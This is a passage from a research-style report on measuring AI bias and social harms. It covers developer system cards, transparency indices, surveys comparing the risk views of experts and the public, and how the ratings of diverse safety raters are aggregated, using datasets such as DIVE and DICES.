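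The incident figures don't measure severity either. An image search that showed a Barbie doll as the first female "CEO" counts as one incident, as does a deepfake scam that cost Canadian immigrants thousands of dollars. The database also depends on what journalists hear about. Rejected candidates rarely learn that a screener was biased, so the 27% figure for discrimination may well be too low.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

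Scores on the best-known measure of openness among large developers have also fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data and computing power. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The first edition, in October 2023, had an average of 37 across 10 companies (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024).

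The drop from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change in behaviour, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, while the index team had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

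The index is a weak guide to social harms because it covers the whole process of making and distributing a model and, as Reuel and colleagues point out, checks for risk evaluations only in general terms. A company could raise its score considerably by describing its data and hardware, without publishing any results on bias.

### Two system cards from September 2026

Individual cards show more clearly what a reader can learn about particular groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). BBQ is a public test that covers age, race, gender, disability, socioeconomic status and other attributes.

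BBQ is a set of questions about people who might fit a stereotype. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to identify who was forgetful. With no other information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A second version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the right answer. The test measures how often the model is right and whether its mistakes tend to match stereotypes (a positive bias score) or go against them (a negative one).

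Mythos 5.1 got 100% of the ambiguous questions right and 89.9% of those with enough context. Its bias scores were 0.03% on the first set and −0.91% on the second. The negative score means it was slightly more likely to wrongly answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

These are good results, but Anthropic gives only overall scores. If the model's errors leaned 5% towards stereotypes about disabled people and 5% away from stereotypes about race, and the two sets of questions were the same size, the combined score would be zero. Anthropic must have the answers it needs to score each category separately. Scores on ambiguous questions are also close to the maximum, so the benchmark can no longer show much difference between models on them.

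Anthropic tested for political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing viewpoints, covering 150 topics, and used a Claude model to grade the responses. Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also says it works only with data labour platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but it gives no pay rates in that passage.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for users under 18, which check whether the model applies OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers. The tests cover six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. They don't test for unequal performance, because they don't compare how well the model serves teenagers and adults. OpenAI also tested requests that combine text with images, including hateful ones.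 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hateful requests, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In its main safety tests, OpenAI counts a response as safe if the company's policies don't disallow it. This is a sensible way to check whether a model follows those policies, but it is only a proxy for safety, because a model can't fail for causing a harm that the policies leave out.

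Both companies publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately only 60% of the time without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, and 94% with them. So the strongest version of the liability argument, that companies hide every bad result, can't be right. But these results describe kinds of request and don't show that the model treats one social group worse than another, which is the sort of finding a plaintiff could use.

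### Tests that nobody publishes

Documents can't show which tests a developer ran but didn't report. Reuel and colleagues planned to give a 0 to any report that disclosed that an evaluation had not been done, but they never found one. If a report doesn't mention bias, the developer may or may not have tested for it.

Reuel and colleagues found that 67% of developers published no results on bias, a share consistent with both widespread concealment and full disclosure. Under the disclosure model in the previous section, 67% would stay silent if 55% of developers had results, and a third of those silent developers would be hiding poor ones. The share would also be 67% if only a third of developers had run a test and all of them had published the results.

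Waiting for a developer to publish results doesn't always help. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and developer-run fairness results became available a year and a half later, after many people had already chosen to use the model. Their publication doesn't show what OpenAI knew at launch.

Reuel and colleagues' interview guide included a question about which evaluations companies had run but left out of their cards, and why, but the paper gives no count of the answers. More of this information may be moving out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. A regulator who receives a developer's full results might correct the developer's errors, but customers and the people affected would be no better informed.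 To learn what a developer found and how it decided what to release, they need internal records or testimony from people who worked there.

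## How developers and the public judge AI risks

Published documents rarely show what a developer's staff believed before a release, but researchers can survey people who work on AI. If the blind-spot argument is right, these people should worry less about harm than the people AI affects. Surveys support this for AI in general, but experts seem roughly as worried about bias as the public is.

### Which values practitioners put first

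In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) recruited three groups in the US: a sample of 743 people matched to the census on gender, age, race, region and income; 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling data); and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed people who failed more than one attention check, the groups had 516, 607 and 140 people, respectively.

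Participants first chose the five most important of 12 values, including safety, privacy and fairness. They then rated how much individual values mattered for imaginary systems that diagnosed disease, assessed loan applicants, matched adverts to viewers or recommended films. Finally, they chose between conflicting values, such as fairness and performance.

In the representative sample, 76% put safety among their top five values. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often, yet on average they rated the values as less important. Both can be true because choosing five values forces people to rank them. Someone who rates fairness 4 out of 5 and everything else 3 will choose fairness, while someone who rates everything 5 may leave it out. The differences in ratings were modest. The largest was for accountability, which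 practitioners rated 0.10 lower than the public, against a baseline of 0.82, after the researchers controlled for demographics and type of system.

Women and Black respondents rated most of the values higher than other people did. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the representative sample, while Black people made up 2.2% of the practitioners and 15% of the sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these differences explain about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings, so hiring a more representative workforce would probably not close most of the gap. Political differences explain more of the practitioners' preference for fairness, accounting for roughly 27% of the difference in how the two groups judged it. About 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample.

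People who reported experiencing discrimination rated fairness no higher than others did and were no more likely to choose it over performance, though they were more likely to choose it over privacy. A developer therefore can't assume that staff who have faced discrimination will argue for fairness when it reduces accuracy.

None of these ratings is an estimate of harm. A practitioner might rate fairness low for a loan system because she cares little about it or because she thinks such systems are already fair. She would be underestimating the risk only if she thinks these systems are fair and they are not.

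### Optimism about AI and worry about bias

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey that asked more directly about benefits and harms. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts, defined as people in the US who had recently presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also much more likely to think AI would benefit them personally (76% compared with 24%).

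The gap between experts and the public varied by harm. 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. But 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions, and slightly more experts than members of the public worried about people getting inaccurate information.

Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Since 74% of the experts were men, this gap raised the overall figure slightly. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's share. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a positive effect. Working in AI, or choosing to, seems to matter more than gender.

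*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers from around the world. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in an earlier survey. But both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

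When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry, 4.5% mentioned bias. Women were twice as likely as men to do so (8% against 4%). The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, but Rao and colleagues found that model cards available that summer seldom mentioned it. The people who write model cards may know about misuse but think it doesn't belong there, or they may worry about different things than the researchers do.

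In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) distinguished how risky people think an AI development is from how likely they think it is. They surveyed 119 academic experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average rating for personal risk was 19 among the experts and 35 among the public.

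The pattern reversed for the statement that AI "prefers certain groups of people". Experts rated the risk at 62 and the public rated it at 38, and experts also thought it much more likely to happen (67 versus 13). Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the difference in risk could be due to chance, but the difference in likelihood is probably too large for that. These experts, at least, don't seem to be overlooking bias.

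The two groups saw almost the same risk in AI deciding whom to hire, promote and dismiss (56 for experts and 58 for the public), but the public rated it more negatively overall (−46, compared with −22 for experts). Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight in their overall judgment, but this finding depends on the method of analysis. Perceived risk had about half as much weight among experts as among the public when the researchers compared individuals, but about the same weight in both groups when they compared the 71 statements.

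### Whose views AI designers take into account

McClain and colleagues also asked how well the people who design AI take account of the experiences and views of six groups. The first two columns of figures in the table give the share who answered "very well" or "somewhat well". The last two are calculated from the survey's results and leave out people who were unsure.

| Group | Experts | Public | Experts with an opinion | Public with an opinion |
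|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 42% | 90% | 67% |
| White adults | 73% | 40% | 91% | 67% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 25% | 64% | 45% |
| Women | 44% | 27% | 54% | 44% |
| Black adults | 27% | 19% | 34% | 33% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% | 17% | 32% | 30% |

Leaving out the roughly four in ten members of the public who were unsure, experts and the public almost agree about how well AI designers take the views of Black and Hispanic adults into account. About half of all experts said designers do this poorly or not at all. With the unsure respondents included, experts appear more satisfied than the public about every group.

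The answers about women fit the blind-spot argument better. Half of the male experts thought designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of the female experts. McClain and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison by race, because only 2% of the experts were Black and 5% Hispanic.

### Attitudes in marginalised groups

National surveys usually include too few people from small minorities to report their views separately. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a US survey that recruited extra trans, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants. The survey had 742 participants in total (University of Michigan, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its questions covered general attitudes, such as whether AI would improve people's lives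 or work and whether participants expected to use it.

Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes. Trans people were more negative than cisgender people. Disabled people, particularly those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions, were more negative than non-disabled people. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots, cites a second study with similar results for trans and nonbinary people.

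Black participants, however, were more positive about AI than white participants. Similarly, 39% of Black adults in the Pew survey expected AI to harm them personally, compared with 45% of white adults. But *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of American adults, notes that race did not consistently predict attitudes in earlier research. It cites one study in which Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI system over a human provider.

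Haimson warns that these results don't mean AI works well for Black communities, and suggests that the positive attitudes may reflect hope or pragmatism. People can be enthusiastic about a technology and still expect a lot from it, which would explain why Black respondents in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues rated fairness more important than other respondents did. A developer that treated positive attitudes as evidence of low risk could therefore neglect a group that its product harms.

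Negative attitudes are also hard to interpret. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists, many of whom refused to use image and text generators. Their objections included the exploitation of workers, which a less biased model would not fix.

### Why a gap does not show who is right

Nobody can yet check a prediction about the next 20 years. Even with hindsight, it might be unclear whether the prediction was right, because judging AI's overall effect means weighing how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, who would suffer it and what others would gain. Suppose a hiring tool helps 90 people find work sooner and wrongly rejects 10. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the tool's effect is positive or harmful.

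Both experts and the public may also misjudge AI's risks. Nearly all the experts in the Pew survey had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, so they probably know more about what the technology can do. But they can understand how a model works without knowing how recruiters will use its scores, and many of them have careers that depend on AI. Some disagreements are about values rather than facts, and Jakesch and colleagues point out that a survey can establish which values people prefer but not which should take priority.

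The general public is also a poor stand-in for the people at risk. A group that makes up 1% of the population can shift the result of a representative poll by at most one percentage point. A developer could be as worried as the average citizen and still badly underestimate the harm to that group.

### Experts and the people who approve releases

Most people in these surveys don't decide whether to release AI systems. About 66% of the Pew experts worked at universities, 21% at private companies, and 40% were students. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and Brauner and colleagues surveyed only academics. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of their 175 practitioners through Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at one large technology company.

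People at companies seem more optimistic. In the Pew survey, 39% of them had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, but no less likely to think AI's impact on different groups matters. Surveys of mostly academics may therefore understate developers' general optimism, and may provide little evidence of how developers judge social harms.

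A survey of conference speakers might include company employees, but it would probably reach few who approve products, such as the psychologists and data scientists responsible for HireVue's models. Even a survey of those people wouldn't fully test the company's claims, because staff might judge a risk accurately in private while their employer publishes a more reassuring assessment.

Little recent research on developers examines how their staff judge harm. The company questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers policies on matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing, which a company can describe without asking its staff for their views. Anthropic surveyed the US public in 2026 and found that people want AI's benefits, fear disruption and expect accountability from the companies that build it. If Anthropic asked the staff who approve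 its models the same questions, it could compare their answers directly with the public's.

Anthropic has surveyed its staff to assess a different risk, so developers can evidently collect such judgements when they want to. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees to judge whether a model could automate research jobs, because the model had scored too high on most of the relevant tests for the results to be informative.

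The closest evidence on bias comes from interviews with nine AI practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025). They described weak enforcement of ethical standards and pressure to put speed ahead of ethical reflection. Their accounts fit the incentive argument, but nine interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

### What a survey would need to show underestimation

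A useful survey would ask the people who wrote and approved an assessment for testable predictions. For example, it might ask what impact ratio they expect for applicants over 50 when a named version of a screener is used for a particular job, rather than whether they worry about bias. They would have to answer confidentially and before seeing any results. An independent team would then measure the same ratio.

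One underestimate wouldn't show that a developer's staff tend to underestimate harm. If they were equally likely to guess too high or too low, at least 15 of 20 independent predictions would be too low only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of bias. Twenty predictions about one product would be weaker evidence, because a single mistake could affect them all.

The survey would also have to include products that the developer held back. Suppose ten screeners each have a true gap in pass rates of 10 percentage points, and staff estimate the gap at 5 points for half of them and 15 for the rest, so their estimates are right on average. If the developer releases only the five that look better, outsiders will find that it underestimated the harm of every product it released. The public would be right to complain, but since the staff had no bias towards good news, the remedy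 would be more accurate testing.

Demeaning portrayal needs a different test, because there is no pass rate to measure. Researchers could show staff an image and ask what share of a group, such as disabled women, would find it demeaning, then ask a sample of that group whether they do. This would directly test whether staff assume that other people share their reactions. Researchers would also have to decide how to treat disagreement within the group.

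## How ratings count minority judgements

Raters often disagree about an image, even when they belong to the same group. A developer that wants a single label has to choose an aggregation rule, which combines the raters' judgements into one. The usual rule is a majority vote, which can discard a minority judgement even when most members of an affected group share it.

### From ratings to a safety score

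A typical test starts with a set of prompts, many of them written to provoke bad answers. Raters judge whether each of the model's outputs is harmful. Some give their own opinion, while others are policy raters, whom the developer has trained to apply written safety guidelines. The developer then combines the judgements on each output into one label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and reports the share of outputs labelled unsafe. It may also use the labels to train an automatic filter that labels new outputs in the same way.

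Most rating tasks use only three to five raters per item, as Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset*. The final score usually leaves out how much the raters disagreed. If the label comes from a majority vote, an output that two of five raters find appalling counts the same as one that no rater objects to. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

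Majority labels can also make a developer's tools look better than they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which filters for toxic comments scored 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 once researchers took account of raters outside the majority.

### A worked example

Suppose a fifth of raters belong to a group whose members flag a particular output as unsafe 80% of the time, and everyone else flags it 30% of the time. The chance that a randomly chosen rater flags it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.40.

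If five random raters vote, the output is labelled unsafe when three, four or five of them flag it:

probability of "unsafe" = 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

If all five raters came from the group, the same calculation with 0.8 in place of 0.4 would give the output a 0.94 chance of failing, whereas a random panel would usually pass it.

About a third of random panels would include nobody from the group. But if the developer reserved one of the five seats for a group member, the chance of an "unsafe" verdict would fall slightly, to 30%. That member would still need two of the other four raters to agree.

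With 25 random raters, the chance of a majority for "unsafe" falls to about 15%, because a larger panel's vote is usually closer to the true average of 40%, which is below half. Adding raters makes the verdict more consistent but no more sensitive to the group's view.

When a minority group of raters disagrees with the majority, that doesn't prove the majority is wrong. Outvoting the group hides a real harm if the output contains an insult that only its members recognise, but may be reasonable if the output is a joke about a football team they support. A developer that sees only the final label won't know that the raters disagreed, so it won't consider whether outvoting the group was reasonable.

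### What DIVE found

The gap in that example is large. To find out how big such gaps are in practice, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) for *Whose View of Safety?*. It contains 637 people's ratings of 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image that an AI model generated from it. The raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. People from at least 20 of these groups rated each pair. The researchers all worked at Google, so DIVE is also an example of a developer's staff investigating weaknesses in the industry's usual methods.

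The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which participants looked for harmless-sounding prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs, 450 involved bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. Raters gave each pair two scores from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), one for how harmful they found it and one for how harmful they thought others would find it.

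Women tended to score harm to themselves higher than men did, with a 0.55 probability that a woman's score was higher than a man's (0.5 means no difference). The probability that a Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's was 0.57, and their average scores were 1.20 and 0.77. Age made almost no difference on this measure (0.503 for the youngest band compared with the oldest). When raters estimated other people's reactions, the probabilities were closer to 0.5, at 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters. A developer that only asks whether an image would offend people in general will therefore miss some of the difference between groups.

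These average gaps are much smaller than the one in the worked example, which would be 0.75 on the same measure. But an average over 1,000 pairs can be small even when the gaps on a few of them are large. To find such cases, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether the two verdicts differed. Panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24–28 bias pairs (about 5–6%) that the rest would probably pass. White panels tended to pass 17 bias pairs that other raters flagged. The choice of panel made no difference for most pairs, but a developer that used only White raters would have missed some bias.

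### Policy raters and automatic classifiers

Rastogi and colleagues also compared the diverse raters with three existing methods: a majority vote of Adversarial Nibbler's policy raters, and the automatic safety classifiers LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. They used the diverse raters' most common score as the reference, taking the higher of each person's two answers. All three methods missed a large share of the bias cases that the diverse raters considered harmful. The policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on explicit ones. All three methods labelled the same 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%) as safe, compared with 38% of the explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones.

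These figures don't measure how often policy raters miss bias in ordinary work, because the researchers chose pairs that people had disagreed about. In 366 of the 1,000 pairs, the person who submitted the image to the challenge called it unsafe and none of the five policy raters agreed. The published counts imply that a majority of policy raters called 53% of the original collection unsafe, but only 24% of the pairs in DIVE. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how the researchers chose the pairs. But they used the same method for all three kinds of content, so their choice of pairs doesn't explain as well why the misses were concentrated in bias.

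The comparison also can't show why the policy raters marked these images safe. Nobody recorded their demographics, so their training and their backgrounds could each explain the difference. They were also answering a different question, so a policy rater might see that an image is insulting and still mark it safe because the guidelines allow it. In that case, the developer should change the guidelines rather than the raters.

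DIVE's raters lived in the US or UK, spoke fluent English, had some education beyond school and had agreed to view harmful content, so they did not represent the public as a whole. People who would find such images most upsetting may have chosen not to take part. The ethnic categories were also broad. "East Asian", for example, included people who identified as Middle Eastern.

### DICES and the stricter experts

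DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), the forerunner of DIVE, came from many of the same researchers. In the part of the dataset that Aroyo and colleagues describe in most detail, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and someone trying to provoke it. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 people whose work seemed careless, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

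Google's in-house safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their labels are evidence against the idea that developers simply underestimate harm. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, and they were usually stricter. They said "unsafe" when the majority said "safe" on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%.

Some of those cases may have had little to do with social harm, because "unsafe" also covered political opinions and brand promotion, which a company might mind more than its users do. The majority rule may also partly explain the crowd's leniency. About a third of all individual ratings were "unsafe", and a threshold below half would have produced more "unsafe" verdicts.

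A later analysis of DIVE also suggests that written guidelines can protect a group better than a diverse crowd does. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared each group's scores with the judgement of all the other raters and with the policy raters' labels. Black groups' scores matched the crowd's judgement least well. But higher scores from Latinx and East Asian groups were the least reliable sign of an "unsafe" label from the policy raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd tended to overlook. If so, a developer that replaced its policy raters with a crowd and a majority vote might serve Black users worse.

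### Error, unclear rules and differences in values

A rater who dissents may have noticed something the others missed, or may have misread the question. Panels are usually too small for a developer to tell which. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect one person's mistake.

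Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement:

- **Error:** raters misunderstand the task or do it badly. The remedy is better training and quality control.
- **Unclear rules:** raters read the same guideline differently. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a history lesson may quote a slur. The remedy is to clarify the guideline.
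- **Differences in values:** raters understand the rule and still disagree about what is harmful. No amount of training will fix this, so the developer has to decide whose view should count.

To separate them, Oesterling and colleagues built Annotator Policy Models. They start with a list of features a conversation might have, such as "the user makes a false claim" or "the model changes the subject", and an AI model marks which ones apply. They then fit a short set of rules that predicts each rater's labels. A rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject. Comparing two raters' rules shows what they disagree about, so the raters don't have to explain their labels.

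In tests, these rules predicted 71–83% of the labels from five AI models. The researchers also told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method identified the difference.

They then applied it to DICES and found all three kinds of disagreement. Some raters had made the error of labelling a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, when the task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had marked such replies safe, but the guidelines didn't settle whether they were.

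The groups differed in what they objected to, not only in how readily they took offence. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough, which people could have taken as medical advice. Raters with a college education objected to this reply, while those with less education did not.

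Oesterling and colleagues' method can't confirm that these are differences in values, although they present them that way. They acknowledge that it shows what raters disagree about but not why, and they don't claim that identity causes the differences. If one group misread the instructions more often than another, its mistakes would look like a distinct set of values. Developers should therefore rule out errors and clarify the guidelines before concluding that a group has different standards.

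An expert who consistently disagrees with a colleague may have different values or may understand the criterion differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI responses about mental health, one expert scored 92% of responses 2 out of 5 for boundaries and disclaimers. When a colleague gave a 4, this expert gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be carelessness, but its consistency doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

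### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters because the models are cheaper and faster. Anthropic, for instance, used a Claude model to grade its tests for political bias. A model could in principle represent people who are hard to recruit, and researchers have tried this by telling models to answer as a member of a particular group.

Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma model. They measured how closely its scores followed each group's on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention a group and 0.23 when it did. Both are weak, and the improvement may have little to do with demographics, because only the prompt that named a group explained that the ratings ran from 0 for safe to 4 for very unsafe.

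*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a larger study, found that such instructions can backfire. It compared 23 openly available models with 971 people who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Models trained to follow instructions matched White raters better than Black raters, by an average equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point on a five-point scale. Telling these models to answer as a particular group moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness.

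In one example, a Reddit comment attacked politicians for trying to tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four ratings are too few to establish what women think of the comment, but the model's answer reflected little of their disagreement.

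AI raters also make different errors about different harms:

- In *StereoTales* (2026), AI models and 247 people in the UK rated how harmful various stereotypes were. The models broadly agreed with the people, but they underestimated the harm of stereotypes about education, employment and income and slightly overestimated it for gender.
- In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), AI models, including GPT-5.5, judged how well AI-generated stories fitted five African cultures. For the Xichangana community, they scored the stories 35–45 points higher than the community's own representatives, who gave an average of 24.5. Those representatives often disagreed with one another, but random disagreement among them wouldn't explain such a large gap in one direction.
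- *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested whether AI models' standards for calling a comment hateful depended on which group the comment targeted. They did in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. For some groups, every model was quicker to find hate, so the errors don't all point towards underestimation.

The pattern in *StereoTales* fits the earlier suggestion that developers look hardest for harms the law recognises and neglect those related to social class. The study also found that AI raters disagreed with one another less than people did, so a developer that gets the same answer from five models may have learned little more than it would from one.

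### Other ways to combine ratings

A developer that wants to protect minority judgements could require fewer votes to call an output unsafe, or change who votes. The table applies several rules to the contested output from the worked example and to a harmless output that each rater has a 10% chance of flagging by mistake. All figures are calculated from these assumptions.

| Rule for calling an output unsafe | Contested output | Harmless output |
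|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 random raters | 32% | 1% |
| Majority of 25 random raters | 15% | Almost 0% |
| Majority of 5, with 1 seat for the group | 30% | 1% |
| Majority of 5, with 3 seats for the group | 72% | 1% |
| Majority of 5, all from the group | 94% | 1% |
| At least 2 of 5 random raters | 66% | 8% |
| At least 1 of 5 random raters | 92% | 41% |

If one rater's judgement is enough to label something harmful, almost every minority judgement counts, but so do many mistakes. Including more raters from the group that sees a harm others miss avoids this problem, but only if the developer already knows which group that is.

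**Reporting distributions.** A developer could publish the full spread of ratings instead of a single label. This would show that 40% of raters objected to the contested output, but not whether some groups objected more than others. Gordon and colleagues point out that decision-makers need to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many. Breaking the results down by group would show any differences between groups, provided that the developer had recorded the raters' demographics and recruited enough people from each group.

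Alternatively, the developer could call an output unsafe if most raters in any one group flag it. With five raters from the group, this would catch the contested output at least 94% of the time. However, checking many groups produces false alarms. With 30 groups of five raters, each wrong 10% of the time, at least one group would wrongly flag a harmless output 23% of the time. The developer could ask a second panel from any group that flags an output to confirm the result. That would cut false alarms to about 0.2% and still catch the contested output about 89% of the time, but it would cost more.

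**Weighted panels.** Giving some groups more seats or giving their votes more weight also works, as the table shows, but no set of weights is neutral. DIVE gave its five ethnic categories roughly equal numbers, so Black raters had about a fifth of the influence, well above their share of the US or UK population. A panel that matched the population would have given them much less. Either choice is defensible, and a developer should say which it made.

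Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning, a way to change the panel without hiring new raters each time. They train a model on past ratings to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The software draws raters who fit that description, predicts their votes and combines them. It repeats this with many juries to measure how much the verdict depends on which raters are drawn, and it can find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

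In a test, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many nonbinary members as the original dataset would have supplied. This changed 14% of the verdicts. Predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same answer for everyone.

Jury learning requires someone to choose whose views count and records that choice, but it doesn't ensure that they choose well. A developer under pressure to release a product could try several juries and keep the most lenient. The jurors' votes are also predictions, which are likely to be least reliable for groups with few raters in the original data. If a jury includes many nonbinary jurors, for example, their predicted votes may all be based on ratings from a handful of people.

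### Objections to counting by group

One objection is that demographics are a poor guide to what any individual thinks. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two studies in which a person's past ratings or stated values predicted their judgements better than their demographics did. Judging by DIVE's figures of 0.55 and 0.57, someone who knew a rater's gender or ethnicity could guess their score only slightly better than chance.

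That is a good reason not to use demographics to predict a particular person's view, but small differences between individuals can become large differences between panels. Suppose 55% of one group would flag an output, compared with 45% of everyone else. Knowing a rater's group would barely help predict their vote. But a majority of a 101-person panel from the group would vote "unsafe" about 84% of the time, compared with 16% for a panel of 101 other people. Reporting only each group's verdict, as "unsafe for one group and safe for another", would therefore greatly exaggerate a gap of ten percentage points.

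Members of the same group also disagree with one another. In DIVE, overall agreement between raters was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among Black raters was 0.26. Of all the combinations of age and ethnicity, the youngest Black raters agreed most, at 0.33, which is still low. Latinx raters aged 44 and over agreed with one another less (0.20) than with people outside their group (0.24), so it makes little sense to speak of that group's view of the images.

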